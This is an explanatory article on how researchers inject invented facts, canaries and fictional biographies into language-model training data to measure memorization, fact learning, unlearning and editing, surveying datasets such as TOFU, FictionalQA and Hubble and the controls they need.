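# Invented facts as a tool for measuring what language models know

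## Why teach a model facts that are not true?

An invented fact is a statement that researchers make up for an experiment. It may describe a person, company or event that never existed, or it may contradict a real fact. Researchers add such statements to a language model's training data, a step called injection, and then test what the model can do with them. They use this method to study how models memorize text and acquire facts, and how developers might change or remove a fact in a trained model. The method is useful because researchers who write the facts and add them to the data know when each fact appeared in training, how many times and in what wording.

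### How a model comes to know things

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a huge, general body of text, mostly from the web. After each batch, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the text. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as sample conversations. Nobody enters facts one by one. If a model puts "Florence" after "Dante was born in", it does so because weights that produce this answer predict the training text better.

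Researchers therefore have to infer what a model knows from its behaviour. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which presents a family of open models built for research on memorization, uses the three usual methods. It measures the probability a model gives to a text or an answer, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and whether the model reproduces the rest of a passage when given its opening.

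These measures can give different results for the same text. When Wei and colleagues put Wikipedia passages into the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, the model's exposure to them could be detected from the probabilities at four copies each, but from word-for-word completion only at 16. Questions can also fail to detect knowledge. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 77.0% of quiz questions correctly, and 89.2% when given the first token of the answer. Some of that gain may come from better guessing, since the first token rules out most wrong answers, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

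### What nobody can find out about a real fact

To measure how many times a model must read a fact before it can use it, researchers need to count how often the fact appears in the training text. This is hard for real facts, such as one linking Dante and Florence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched 2.1 terabytes of training text for documents that named both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. The search took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then read a sample of 300 matching documents. A third contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest were no use. Such a search also misses any document that gives the fact without naming both the subject and the answer. The quiz facts typically turned up between 100 and 100,000 times, in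 wordings that nobody has catalogued.

A model can also give a correct answer without having memorized it. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The sentence may well be in the training data, but the name is common enough as a placeholder that a model could produce it without having read that sentence. In the largest models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an older criterion counted as memorized were common in this way.

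Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting training text. They pretrained a model, collected passages that it completed exactly, removed those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some remained as shorter fragments, and some followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When Liu and colleagues also deleted approximate matches, the share completed fell to about 1%, which suggests that leftover near-copies were the main cause.

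What one would really like to know is how the same model would have answered had it never met the fact. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned that wish into a definition. For a training document x,

memorization of x = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x).

A document that every model predicts well scores near zero, however often it occurs. The definition is sound, but estimating the score takes an enormous amount of compute. To estimate it for real text, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300.

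Removing real facts from a model's training data also damages the model in other ways. Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document they had linked to a few hundred quiz questions, about 30% of the corpus, and retrained a model of 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy on the affected questions fell, as expected, but losing that much training data changes much more about a model than its knowledge of a few hundred facts.

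### The basic design

Invented facts avoid this problem because they are easy to add to a corpus, while real facts are hard to remove. The original corpus already serves as the version without the invented fact. The experimenter injects the fact a known number of times and compares the resulting model with one trained identically except for the injected text. Any difference between the two models on questions about the fact, beyond the ordinary variation between training runs, is the effect of the injection.

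For example, experimenters might invent a glassblower, Berit Halloway, who learned her trade in Antwerp. They would write 16 short documents that mention this and add them to the training data of one of two otherwise identical models. Then they would ask both models where Halloway learned to blow glass, with four cities as options. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| | Venice | Antwerp | Prague | Boston |
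|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the fact | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Model with the fact | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The injection raised the probability of the right answer by 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Without the twin, an experimenter would have credited the documents with the full 0.70. The error would be larger if the invented fact were a likely one. Had Halloway trained in Venice, the untouched model would have picked the right city with a probability of 0.55, only because Venice is famous for glass, and a plain accuracy test would have marked its answer about an invented person correct. A single fact is weak evidence, so experimenters average over many.

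*Hubble* is about the clearest published case. Wei and colleagues trained models in pairs on the same corpus, a standard version and a "perturbed" version with extra texts inserted between ordinary documents. These texts include real book passages and test questions as well as made-up biographies, such as that of Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona. Each text was randomly assigned to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts assigned zero insertions allow a second comparison, within the perturbed model, between texts of the same kind that it did and did not see in training. Before inserting anything, the team removed 7,540 documents from the corpus that matched a planned insertion and would have made the counts wrong. All the insertions together made up 0.08% of the smaller training corpus, too little to hurt the models' general performance.

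Pretraining two models to study one question is expensive. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread the expense over ten experiments, one of them on fictional entities, by running them all in a single training run of 210 billion tokens. They compared the resulting model with an existing public model that had the same design and almost the same training. Together, the ten experiments changed 1.8% of the data. In the experiment on fictional entities, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts every 1,000 training steps, then raised or lowered how often those facts appeared in the remaining data.

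Invented facts also let researchers control how often a model is exposed to each fact, which helps answer questions that would be hard to study with real ones. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured how much exposure to a fact in one language helps a model answer in another. With real facts, they would have had to count exposures separately in each language, which they say is often intractable. They instead wrote 2,048 facts about things like Cultramive, a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and injected each one into the training data 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language. Models trained on none of the facts scored around chance. In a small English–Arabic model, an exposure in the other language was worth 0.9% of an exposure in the language of the question.

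Real facts about recent or obscure events would also work, provided that someone checks that the model does not know them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) used 291 real, dated facts, among them drug approvals, lottery draws and rocket launches, and probed the model on each kind before training. The model failed on every recent drug approval and got 53% on household drugs. The difference was due to fame, since a model of that size knows few obscure facts of any date, although it first looked like an effect of time. The check works, but it has to be repeated for every model, and as with all such probes, a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. A generated fact is new because of how it was made, so its novelty does not depend on a probe.

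### Terms for what a model can keep or lose

Verbatim memorization means reproducing a training passage word for word. For example, given the first half of a sentence from one of the 16 Halloway documents, the model writes the second half. Factual memorization means being able to use the fact in wording the model never saw, for instance by answering "Which Belgian port did Halloway train in?" A model can do either without the other. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction and found signs that the two may arise under different conditions.

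Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. If it succeeded, the Halloway model would go back to favouring Venice. The result should therefore match the behaviour of a model that never had the fact, the standard that *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applied to invented authors. Knowledge editing means changing a trained model to replace a fact it holds or add a new one. If the edit changes where Halloway learned her trade to Ghent, the model should answer accordingly.

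How hard either job is depends on three properties of the fact. Entanglement is how much removing one piece of knowledge damages others, as when a model that loses the fact that Halloway trained in Antwerp also gets worse at questions about real glassblowers. Redundancy is the number of separate places and wordings in the training data that carry the same knowledge. If a museum catalogue and an obituary both mention Antwerp, deleting the catalogue achieves little. Inferability is how easily the model can work out a missing fact from the facts it retains. A model that has lost the city but still connects Halloway with a teacher who never worked outside Antwerp can infer the city in one step.

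### Canaries

The method began with planted secrets, which are much simpler than facts. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues worried that a text-completion model trained on private messages might reveal one user's secrets to another. They added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to a small corpus of financial news and trained a model of about 600,000 parameters on it, far too small to store the corpus word for word. When given the sentence up to "078-", the model completed the number. They called such planted secrets canaries, after the bird in the coal mine.

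A canary is random for a reason. Nothing else in the training data helps to predict it, and learning it does nothing for the model's ordinary task, so any trace of it must come from the planted copies. Randomness also supplies the comparison. Before training, every other number of the same length was as good a candidate as the one that the experimenters drew. Carlini and colleagues could therefore rank the canary by probability among all the candidates they might have planted and did not, and needed no second model. Their measure, exposure, is

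exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret).

"The Secret Sharer" planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a model's training data. Nine digits allow 10⁹ candidates, which can be ranked by how likely the model finds each one. Exposure is log₂ of the number of candidates, here about 29.9, minus log₂ of the planted number's rank. The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was 29.9 − log₂(1) = 29.9, the maximum. At rank 1,000 it would have been 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. Each additional point of exposure halves the list an attacker has to search. A secret that left no trace in the model would have an exposure of about 1, because its rank would typically fall near the middle.

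Exposure measures a secret's rank, not the chance of recovering it. In this experiment, the most likely first digit was 0 but the top-ranked number began with 2, so a user who accepted the model's suggestions would have missed it. Exposure also depends on more than the secret and its number of copies. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned current models on four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.29. In one model, moving a code's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. Planting other canaries alongside a code could also raise its exposure.

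The largest effect came from inferability, meaning whether the model could work out the code from the request. The codes always appeared in the reply that the model had to learn. When a code was also visible in the request, the model could copy it, and the median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. When the code was blacked out in the request, the median reached the maximum by 16 appearances. Repetition alone was not enough to make these models memorize a code they could copy.

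A canary is a random number with no paraphrase, so it can reveal verbatim memorization but not factual memorization. No other sentence implies it, and removing it damages no related facts, so it can't be used to study inferability or entanglement among facts. Dora Sloan's biography contains both kinds of material, her university and a long random identifier. Wei and colleagues found that models memorized such attributes differently, sometimes keeping one item from a document and missing another. Kirchenbauer and colleagues moved further from the canary and wrote whole news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about events that never happened. Pretrained models picked these up quickly because the prose resembled ordinary web text. The drawback is that a model can often guess something about a plausible story, which it can't do with a random nine-digit number.

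## How are invented facts made?

Ways of inventing facts differ mainly in how realistic the results are, from random numbers to believable news stories. More realistic text also gives a model more clues for guessing the fact.

### From number codes to false claims about real people

The most artificial design uses no natural language. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) generate facts such as (125, 2, 48), meaning that relation 2 of subject 125 has the value 48. A program adds a few filler tokens to turn each fact into a "sentence", and a small model trains only on these sentences. In English, unrelated facts can share a token, as when "Paris" appears in the names of a city and a person. Here every token has a single role, so no such overlap can connect one fact with another. Iofinova and Alistarh describe this as trading realism for precise measurement. The model knows no English,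 so it can't be used to test how an invented fact interacts with real ones.

Template biographies put a similar table of values into English. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created 100,000 people by randomly drawing a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer for each. A program put these values into ready-made sentences, choosing from about 50 templates per attribute. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked at Meta Platforms. The draws are independent, so her birthday can't be guessed from her university. The exception is a sixth attribute, the city where she worked, which is determined by her employer's headquarters. So many of the employers are based in New York that always answering "New York" scores well on this attribute.

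Templates make stiff prose, so Allen-Zhu and Li also had a Llama model write biographies from the same attributes. The resulting text was smoother but included facts that they had not chosen. For example, Llama described Forger as an avid reader who loves traveling and who moved to Menlo Park to join "Facebook's team". The attributes did not include reading or traveling, and the mention of Facebook probably comes from what Llama had already learned about Meta.

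In a question-and-answer profile, a language model writes most of the content. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. For use in tests, GPT-4 also paraphrased the answers and wrote false ones in the same format, such as romance. The prose is natural, but the model under study trains on these questions, so a right answer to one of them may be verbatim memorization, which is why the paraphrases matter.

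In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the language model less freedom. They took 250 names from a name-generating program and drew 20 attributes for each person from fixed lists. They used templates to turn these into questions and answers, then had GPT-5.4-mini refine the wording and translate it from English into 11 other languages. Human annotators checked the results.

Web-style documents embed facts in longer text. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, gave GPT-4 short passages based on Wikipedia and told it to write similar but longer descriptions with invented people, countries and events. One of the 120 results describes the fortieth government of Mars, which was led by a statesman named Zorgon and opened embassies on two moons of Jupiter. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted events closer to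 ordinary life for FictionalQA, and one of theirs concerns an entrepreneur, Lila Sorvino, and her AI-driven ice cream carts. Such documents have the drawback of containing many details that no one has listed.

The most realistic invented facts are false statements about real things. The CounterFact dataset, introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), contains 21,919 of them, including the claims that Pierre Curie worked in medicine and that Liberty Island is in Scotland. Each record starts from a true statement and replaces its last part with another value of the same type, such as a different field of work. Each record also has two paraphrases and typically ten prompts about "neighbours", real subjects that share the original property. For example, if a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower outside Paris, it should still place the Louvre in Paris.

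If the subject is real, however, the model may already have learned the true fact from an unknown number of documents. It may also have the fact wrong. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the false statement a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the cases tested.

| Kind | Typical dataset | Size | What the designer controls | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
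| Number codes | Behemoth, by Iofinova and Alistarh | 120,000 subjects, 6 facts each | Every fact, token and sentence pattern | Natural language and links to real knowledge |
| Template biographies | bioS, by Allen-Zhu and Li | 100,000 people, 6 attributes each | Attribute values, wording and number of exposures | Natural style and most connections between facts |
| Question-and-answer profiles | TOFU, by Maini and colleagues | 200 authors, 20 questions each | Main attributes of each author, which authors to forget | Separation between training text and test, full control of details |
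| Web-style documents | FictionalQA, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 100 events, 1,500 documents, 3,036 questions | Events, styles and which documents to hold out | An exact count of each fact's appearances, protection against guessing |
| Real subjects with false properties | CounterFact, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* | 21,919 records | The false value, paraphrases and neighbouring facts | A model with no earlier knowledge of the subject |

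### Why the generating model needs random attributes

A language model asked to invent a random author tends to produce a typical one. Maini and colleagues saw this when they generated 50 trial authors for TOFU with a generic prompt. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, very many of them in 1975, and August was a particularly common birth month. Most of the book titles contained words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". The authors had similar upbringings and a "magical" writing style, and none wrote self-help books.

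This sameness would spoil an unlearning test. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 50 authors were born in 1975. A model that had forgotten everything about one author could still have learned from the others to answer "1975". If it always gave that answer, it would be right 60% of the time, and the test would count this as a failure to forget. The model might also favour 1975 before it had seen any of the profiles, since it learned from much the same web text as GPT-4. Maini and colleagues wanted to keep such biases out of the data because they would give the model another way to produce the facts it was supposed to forget.

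For the final dataset, Maini and colleagues chose each invented author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations, and specified them in the prompt to GPT-4. To vary the book titles, they took random keywords from two books in each genre, using a list from the book website Goodreads, and told GPT-4 to base its titles on them. One of the resulting authors is Jaime Vasquez, a true-crime writer from Santiago, Chile, born in 1958 to a chef and a writer. They inspected the new profiles manually and judged them significantly more diverse, and the words "tides" and "shadows" no longer dominated the vocabulary.

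Some patterns remained, because GPT-4 still chose each name to suit the author's birthplace, gender and birth year. For example, "Vasquez" suggests a Spanish-speaking country. *LUME LLM unlearning with multitask evaluations* left fewer choices to the model that wrote its stories. Programs supplied the genre, the characters' names and the cities, which came from a Dungeons & Dragons town generator for the fantasy stories. Mixtral then used these details to write a story of 150 to 200 words. Two of the researchers read each story and removed those too similar to earlier ones, which left 393.

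### The FictionalQA pipeline

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used GPT-4o at every main stage of FictionalQA. They began with 100 seed events, each a one-paragraph premise. To vary the seeds, they included a year and some random words in every prompt for inspiration. They also used each prompt to rule out time travel, space travel and stock phrases such as "in a world", and to ask for events on Earth that might have happened but never did.

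GPT-4o next expanded each seed into a structured fact sheet listing entities, events, locations, times and reasons. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents in five styles: five news articles, three social media feeds, two encyclopedia entries, three corporate manuals and two blog posts. This gave 1,500 documents in total. Because the documents about an event share a fact sheet, they can repeat the same facts in very different prose.

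GPT-4o then wrote five questions with answers for each document, for a total of 7,500 questions. One seed event involves a sound-absorbing moat. A question based on an encyclopedia entry asks where people first built the moat, and one based on a corporate manual asks about the first pilot test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol". The answer to both is Lake Ypsilon.

Many questions about invented events can be answered without the source document, because the question hints at the answer or the answer is easy to guess. To find these questions, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt every question twice, once with only the question ("blind") and once with the source document as well ("informed"). It could reply that it did not know. GPT-4o then graded both attempts. The researchers dropped every question it had answered correctly blind, along with exact duplicates, and kept 3,036. The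 dataset includes the informed grades, so other researchers can also drop questions that GPT-4o could not answer even with the document.

The blind attempt only removes questions that GPT-4o can answer in its own words, and a multiple-choice version of the same question may be easier. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took the wrong options from the answers to other questions, using a smaller model to pick those that best matched the right answer in grammatical form. The model often picked badly, and the phrase "Western and Eastern" appears in nearly a third of the option lists. When a question asks who left instructions for building a steeple, the options are "Western and Eastern", "The Source", the title of a work about a "Brow Society", and William Linton. A reader who has never heard of the steeple would choose Linton. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later had another model write better options,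 but their published experiments use the original ones.

The random words also didn't determine the names, so GPT-4o chose them. The wrong options for the question about Lila Sorvino's ice cream carts include Dr. Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott. One example proves little, but it looks like the same tendency to repeat that put the word "whispers" in so many of the first TOFU authors' book titles.

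### Choices in designing a dataset

A designer has to decide how much of a fact to invent. *The KITMUS Test* (Arodi, Pömsl and colleagues, 2022) tries several degrees of invention, although it puts the facts in the prompt instead of training models on them. It may describe a politician's work in made-up words, as "ehemting smorbtly", or as an absurd task in real words. The occupation can also be invented, such as "popesmer". Made-up words have few associations that could help a model guess, but sentences full of them hardly resemble the text that models normally learn from.

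Combining invented and real names is a compromise. For *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a language model listed fictional entities, such as universities resembling MIT, and a program paired each one at random with a real object. The model under study then has to learn a new link but no new word for the answer. Random pairing makes the answer harder to guess from the name. In the biographies that Wei and colleagues inserted for *Hubble*, the nationalities were random but the names fitted them, which made the people more plausible but their nationalities easier to guess.

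The number of ways each fact is worded affects which form of memorization an experiment can detect. In a follow-up to their first biography study, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about some of the people, and then tested them on questions about the others. With one biography per person, the models answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five, in different wordings and sentence orders, they answered over 96% correctly. If each fact is written only one way, a model may therefore learn the passage but be unable to use the fact.

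However, varied wording makes it hard to study how repeating a passage leads to verbatim memorization, though the experimenter can still count exposures to the fact. With 50 templates for each of six sentences, in any order, there are 50⁶ × 6!, or about 11 trillion, possible biographies of one person. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) points out that 1,000 exposures are then unlikely to include the same text twice. Chang and colleagues tested both repeated and varied wording by injecting the same passage ten times in one condition and a different paraphrase each time in another. In a third condition, they injected the passage only once.

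Isolated facts make it easier to interpret a right answer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses biographies in which no fact follows from another, so a correct answer shows recall and not reasoning. Stories allow harder tests. Chang and colleagues wrote 15 sentences with missing endings for each passage: five copied from the passage, five paraphrased, and five that required combining facts from several of its sentences to complete. But a story makes exposures harder to count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fixed the number of documents about each event, but not the number that mention a particular fact. Lake Ypsilon might appear in two of the 15 documents or in all of them, and an experimenter would have to search the text to find out.

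Teaching a model invented facts by fine-tuning takes little compute. Maini and colleagues needed only five passes over the TOFU questions and two graphics processors. Iofinova and Alistarh object that a model may store facts from fine-tuning differently from facts it learned early in training. Training from scratch on invented data avoids this problem, but usually produces a small model trained on nothing else. As a compromise, Chang and colleagues took saved copies of OLMo, an openly documented model, from partway through its pretraining and resumed training with the original data and settings, replacing part of a batch with invented passages every 100 steps.

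Wei and colleagues pretrained models from scratch and injected their texts throughout, which is closest to how models are exposed to real facts. They kept each text whole and put at most one in any training sequence. But even their longest runs used only 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether data like theirs would have any observable effect in pretraining on a trillion tokens, where its share might fall to 0.0005%.

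The share of fiction in the training data is also a design choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned on batches of 128 sequences, of which 5% on average were fiction and the rest ordinary web text. When they tried 50% and 100% fiction, the models appeared to memorize the documents verbatim without ever improving on related text they had not seen. With a fixed share, however, smaller training sets repeat sooner. At about six fictional sequences per step, a set of 1,000 documents lasts roughly 150 steps before it repeats, but a set of 66 fact sheets lasts only about ten. Any difference in results between the two sets could therefore be partly due to repetition.

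An experiment can also fail because invented facts make up too little of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models of 70 million parameters on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero until they made up about 30% of the data, then rose quickly. More training barely helped. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues argue that a small model reduces its total prediction error most by using its limited capacity on web text, until the biographies are common enough that learning them reduces the error more. Larger models start learning the biographies at smaller shares.

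*Hubble* and FictionalQA succeeded with far less fiction, probably because they used larger models and gave them fewer facts to learn. The number of facts is easier to change than the size of the model. When Gu and colleagues kept the share of biographies low but used only a random subset of the people, each person appeared more often, and the models memorized more biographies in total.

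## Do the controls hold?

An experiment with invented facts depends on four conditions: the model has no prior knowledge of the facts, the injected text is its only source for them, the experimenter knows how often the model encountered each one, and the facts are independent of everything else the model knows. Each condition can fail, sometimes in ways that a before-and-after comparison doesn't reveal.

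### What models know beforehand

Inventing facts does remove most prior knowledge. *MemGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents retain information over long tasks, first used real documents. Agents with no access to their memory still scored between 0.70 and 0.85, because the underlying model already knew many of the answers. *MemGym* then replaced the real names and numbers with invented ones, and the average score without memory fell to 0.113, against 0.808 with full memory. Repairs to other parts of the test in the meantime may account for some of the drop.

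FictionalQA passes a similar check. Language models got only 1% to 3% of its questions right in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) when they had to answer in their own words without the documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that before training, models could almost never complete the last 50 tokens of a document.

On the multiple-choice version, however, Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answered about 31% of the questions correctly before it had seen any of the fiction. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, and the rest probably came from wrong options that were easy to rule out. A test with a baseline this far above zero needs a careful control, and the FictionalQA training experiment shows how much the result can depend on the choice of control.

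### The FictionalQA training experiment

Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models of up to 8 billion parameters on the fictional documents, but never on the questions. They used base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to act as assistants. Each run began with 50 steps of ordinary web text before they mixed in the fiction. Most runs ended after about 500 steps, well before the strongest models had memorized the documents word for word.

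The team divided the fiction in several ways:

- In the event split, the models trained on every document about two-thirds of the events and on nothing about the remaining third.
- In the document split, they read about every event, but the team held out one document in each style.
- In the style splits, the team held out all the news articles or all the blog posts.
- In the fact-sheet split, the models trained on the structured fact sheets for 66 events instead of the documents.

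As a control, the team trained a model on web text alone. Its accuracy on the fictional questions stayed flat, so the other models' gains came from the fiction and not from further training. The control model had only 1 billion parameters, so strictly it is comparable only to the smallest models. The models trained on the fiction did not get better at predicting the answers to real quiz questions, which suggests that the fiction had not made them better at quizzes in general.

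These checks show that the fiction caused the gains, but not that the models learned the facts in it. The event split can test whether they did, because a model cannot have learned facts about events it never read about. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| | Questions | Right before training | Right after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in training | 1,984 | 633 (31.91%) | 899 (45.31%) | 13.4 points |
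| Events held out | 1,052 | 321 (30.51%) | 457 (43.44%) | 12.9 points |

Without the second row, the experiment would look like a clear case of learning facts from documents. With it, the part of the gain that depends on having read about the event is

(45.31 − 31.91) − (43.44 − 30.51) = 13.40 − 12.93 = 0.47 percentage points.

That is about nine of the 1,984 questions. If each question is treated as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 1.7 points, so the result is compatible with no effect. The true uncertainty is larger because many questions are about the same event.

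Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly "distributionally, not atomically", meaning that they learned what this body of fiction is like in general, including what its answers tend to look like, more than particular facts. For example, one held-out question was about who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", and the options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and Thomas Bright. The model chose "tie" before training and Thomas Bright afterwards, although it had read nothing about him. A greater tendency to answer "who" questions with a person's name would be enough to explain the change.

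More than a quarter of the apparent learning consisted of the model dropping one absurd answer, the stray phrase "Western and Eastern". The model had originally chosen this phrase in 26% of the questions it newly got right about training events, and 30% of those about held-out events.

To look for a more specific link between the two groups of events, the team compared the names and words in the training documents with those in the documents behind the held-out questions that the model had started answering correctly. The overlap was no higher than for other questions, so shared vocabulary does not explain which questions improved. The team also suspects that documents about different events resemble each other more than intended.

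Even so, the models may have learned some facts. Some questions have several nearly correct options, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity" for what a diary came to symbolize. A model that had learned the fact could still pick the wrong option, which may be why even the largest models levelled off at around 50%. Ambiguous questions like these, and easy ones that a model can answer without having learned the fact, both shrink the difference that the experiment was designed to detect.

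The document split also provides some evidence of factual learning. Every model improved more at predicting held-out documents when it had trained on other documents about the same events than when the events were new to it. The difference was small, but the amount of text cannot explain it, because both splits provide about 1,000 training documents.

The fact sheets produced the smallest gains, even though they state the facts most plainly and the models had memorized most of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues think this fits their other result. If models benefit mainly from the general character of the fictional prose, a bare list of names, places and dates contains little of it. Repetition is another possible cause. By step 500, a model would have trained on each sheet about 40 times, but on each document in the larger sets only about three times.

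### Correcting for guesses

Guessing can also inflate scores on open-ended questions. Maini and colleagues tested two models on the TOFU questions before and after fine-tuning on them. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Before fine-tuning, when the models' training data had not included the invented authors, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44.

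These scores do not mean that the models knew a third or more of the facts. The ten-word reference answer about one author is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that answers "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance" matches eight of those words and scores 0.8, although it gets the genre, the only important part, wrong. The model could copy most of the matching words from the question.

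A baseline makes the later scores easier to interpret. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.87, so Phi seems to have learned almost as much. One simple correction is to calculate how much of the available room for improvement each model used:

corrected score = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

For Llama this gives (0.985 − 0.364) ÷ (1 − 0.364) = 0.98, and for Phi (0.869 − 0.440) ÷ (1 − 0.440) = 0.77. The gap between the models nearly doubles because Phi had a higher baseline score, which has nothing to do with knowing the facts. The baseline also matters for unlearning, because a model that had completely forgotten an author would still score well above zero. Pushing its score to zero would require damaging its ability to answer in sentences.

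Even this baseline is too low, because fine-tuning also teaches a model the format of the answers. A better comparison is a model that has learned the same kind of material without the facts being tested. Maini and colleagues therefore fine-tuned retain models on most of the invented authors, leaving out those to be forgotten, and compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers written to the same template. On the omitted authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the retain models from the original pretrained model. Unlike in FictionalQA, learning about some invented authors had not detectably helped with the others. One likely reason is that all the answers had the same form, so knowing the style did not favour the right one.

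How easy a fact is to guess also depends on which value the experimenter invented. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) wrote two conflicting sets of facts about the same invented people. Mira Telka, for example, is an astrophysicist in one set and an architect in the other. A model that had never seen either set got 14.9% of the questions right when graded against one and 5.2% when graded against the other. The difference came entirely from the answer key, since the model's answers were the same both times.

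In the same study, a model fine-tuned directly on invented biographies reproduced 32.6% of the names and other entities in them. A baseline model trained only on real biographies produced 10.3% of the same entities by chance, so guesswork could account for nearly a third of what looked like memorization.

Researchers who study real books have the same problem, but controls are harder for them to build. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticizes an experiment that fine-tuned a model on Haruki Murakami's novels and then tried to extract books by other authors. The change of author was meant to rule out that the model had merely adapted to one writer's style. However, each prompt summarized the passage it was meant to elicit, so the model could have assembled short matches from the summary. The experimenters also found more matches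 after training on real books than after training on synthetic stories. According to the critique, the two kinds of text change a model in different ways, so this difference doesn't have to come from memorization.

A control can be contaminated. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) pairs each book in the training data with a similar book that was not in it, and counts a passage as memorized only if it scores higher than anything in the second book. It pairs *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", a poem the model had seen in training. Those quotations had to be removed to make the comparison fair. With invented facts, an experimenter can generate more items than needed and leave a random selection out of training, as Wei and colleagues did in *Hubble*.

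### Are invented facts independent of real ones?

Training a model on invented biographies can change what it writes about real people, even if the biographies mention no real person. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on biographies and asked it to write about real people who weren't in the fine-tuning data. After ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies, 32.7% of the model's factual claims were correct, compared with 15.4% after fine-tuning on invented ones. The researchers favour the explanation that a model trained to state facts it doesn't know learns to make up plausible details in general.

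The effect also occurs with real facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on facts it had not known. At the best point in training, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions whose answers it had known best before. After 50 passes over the new facts, that share had fallen to 55.8%. The training and test questions had no subjects or answers in common, so the new facts did not contradict the old ones. Stopping early prevented most of the damage, but at that point the model had learned few of the new facts.

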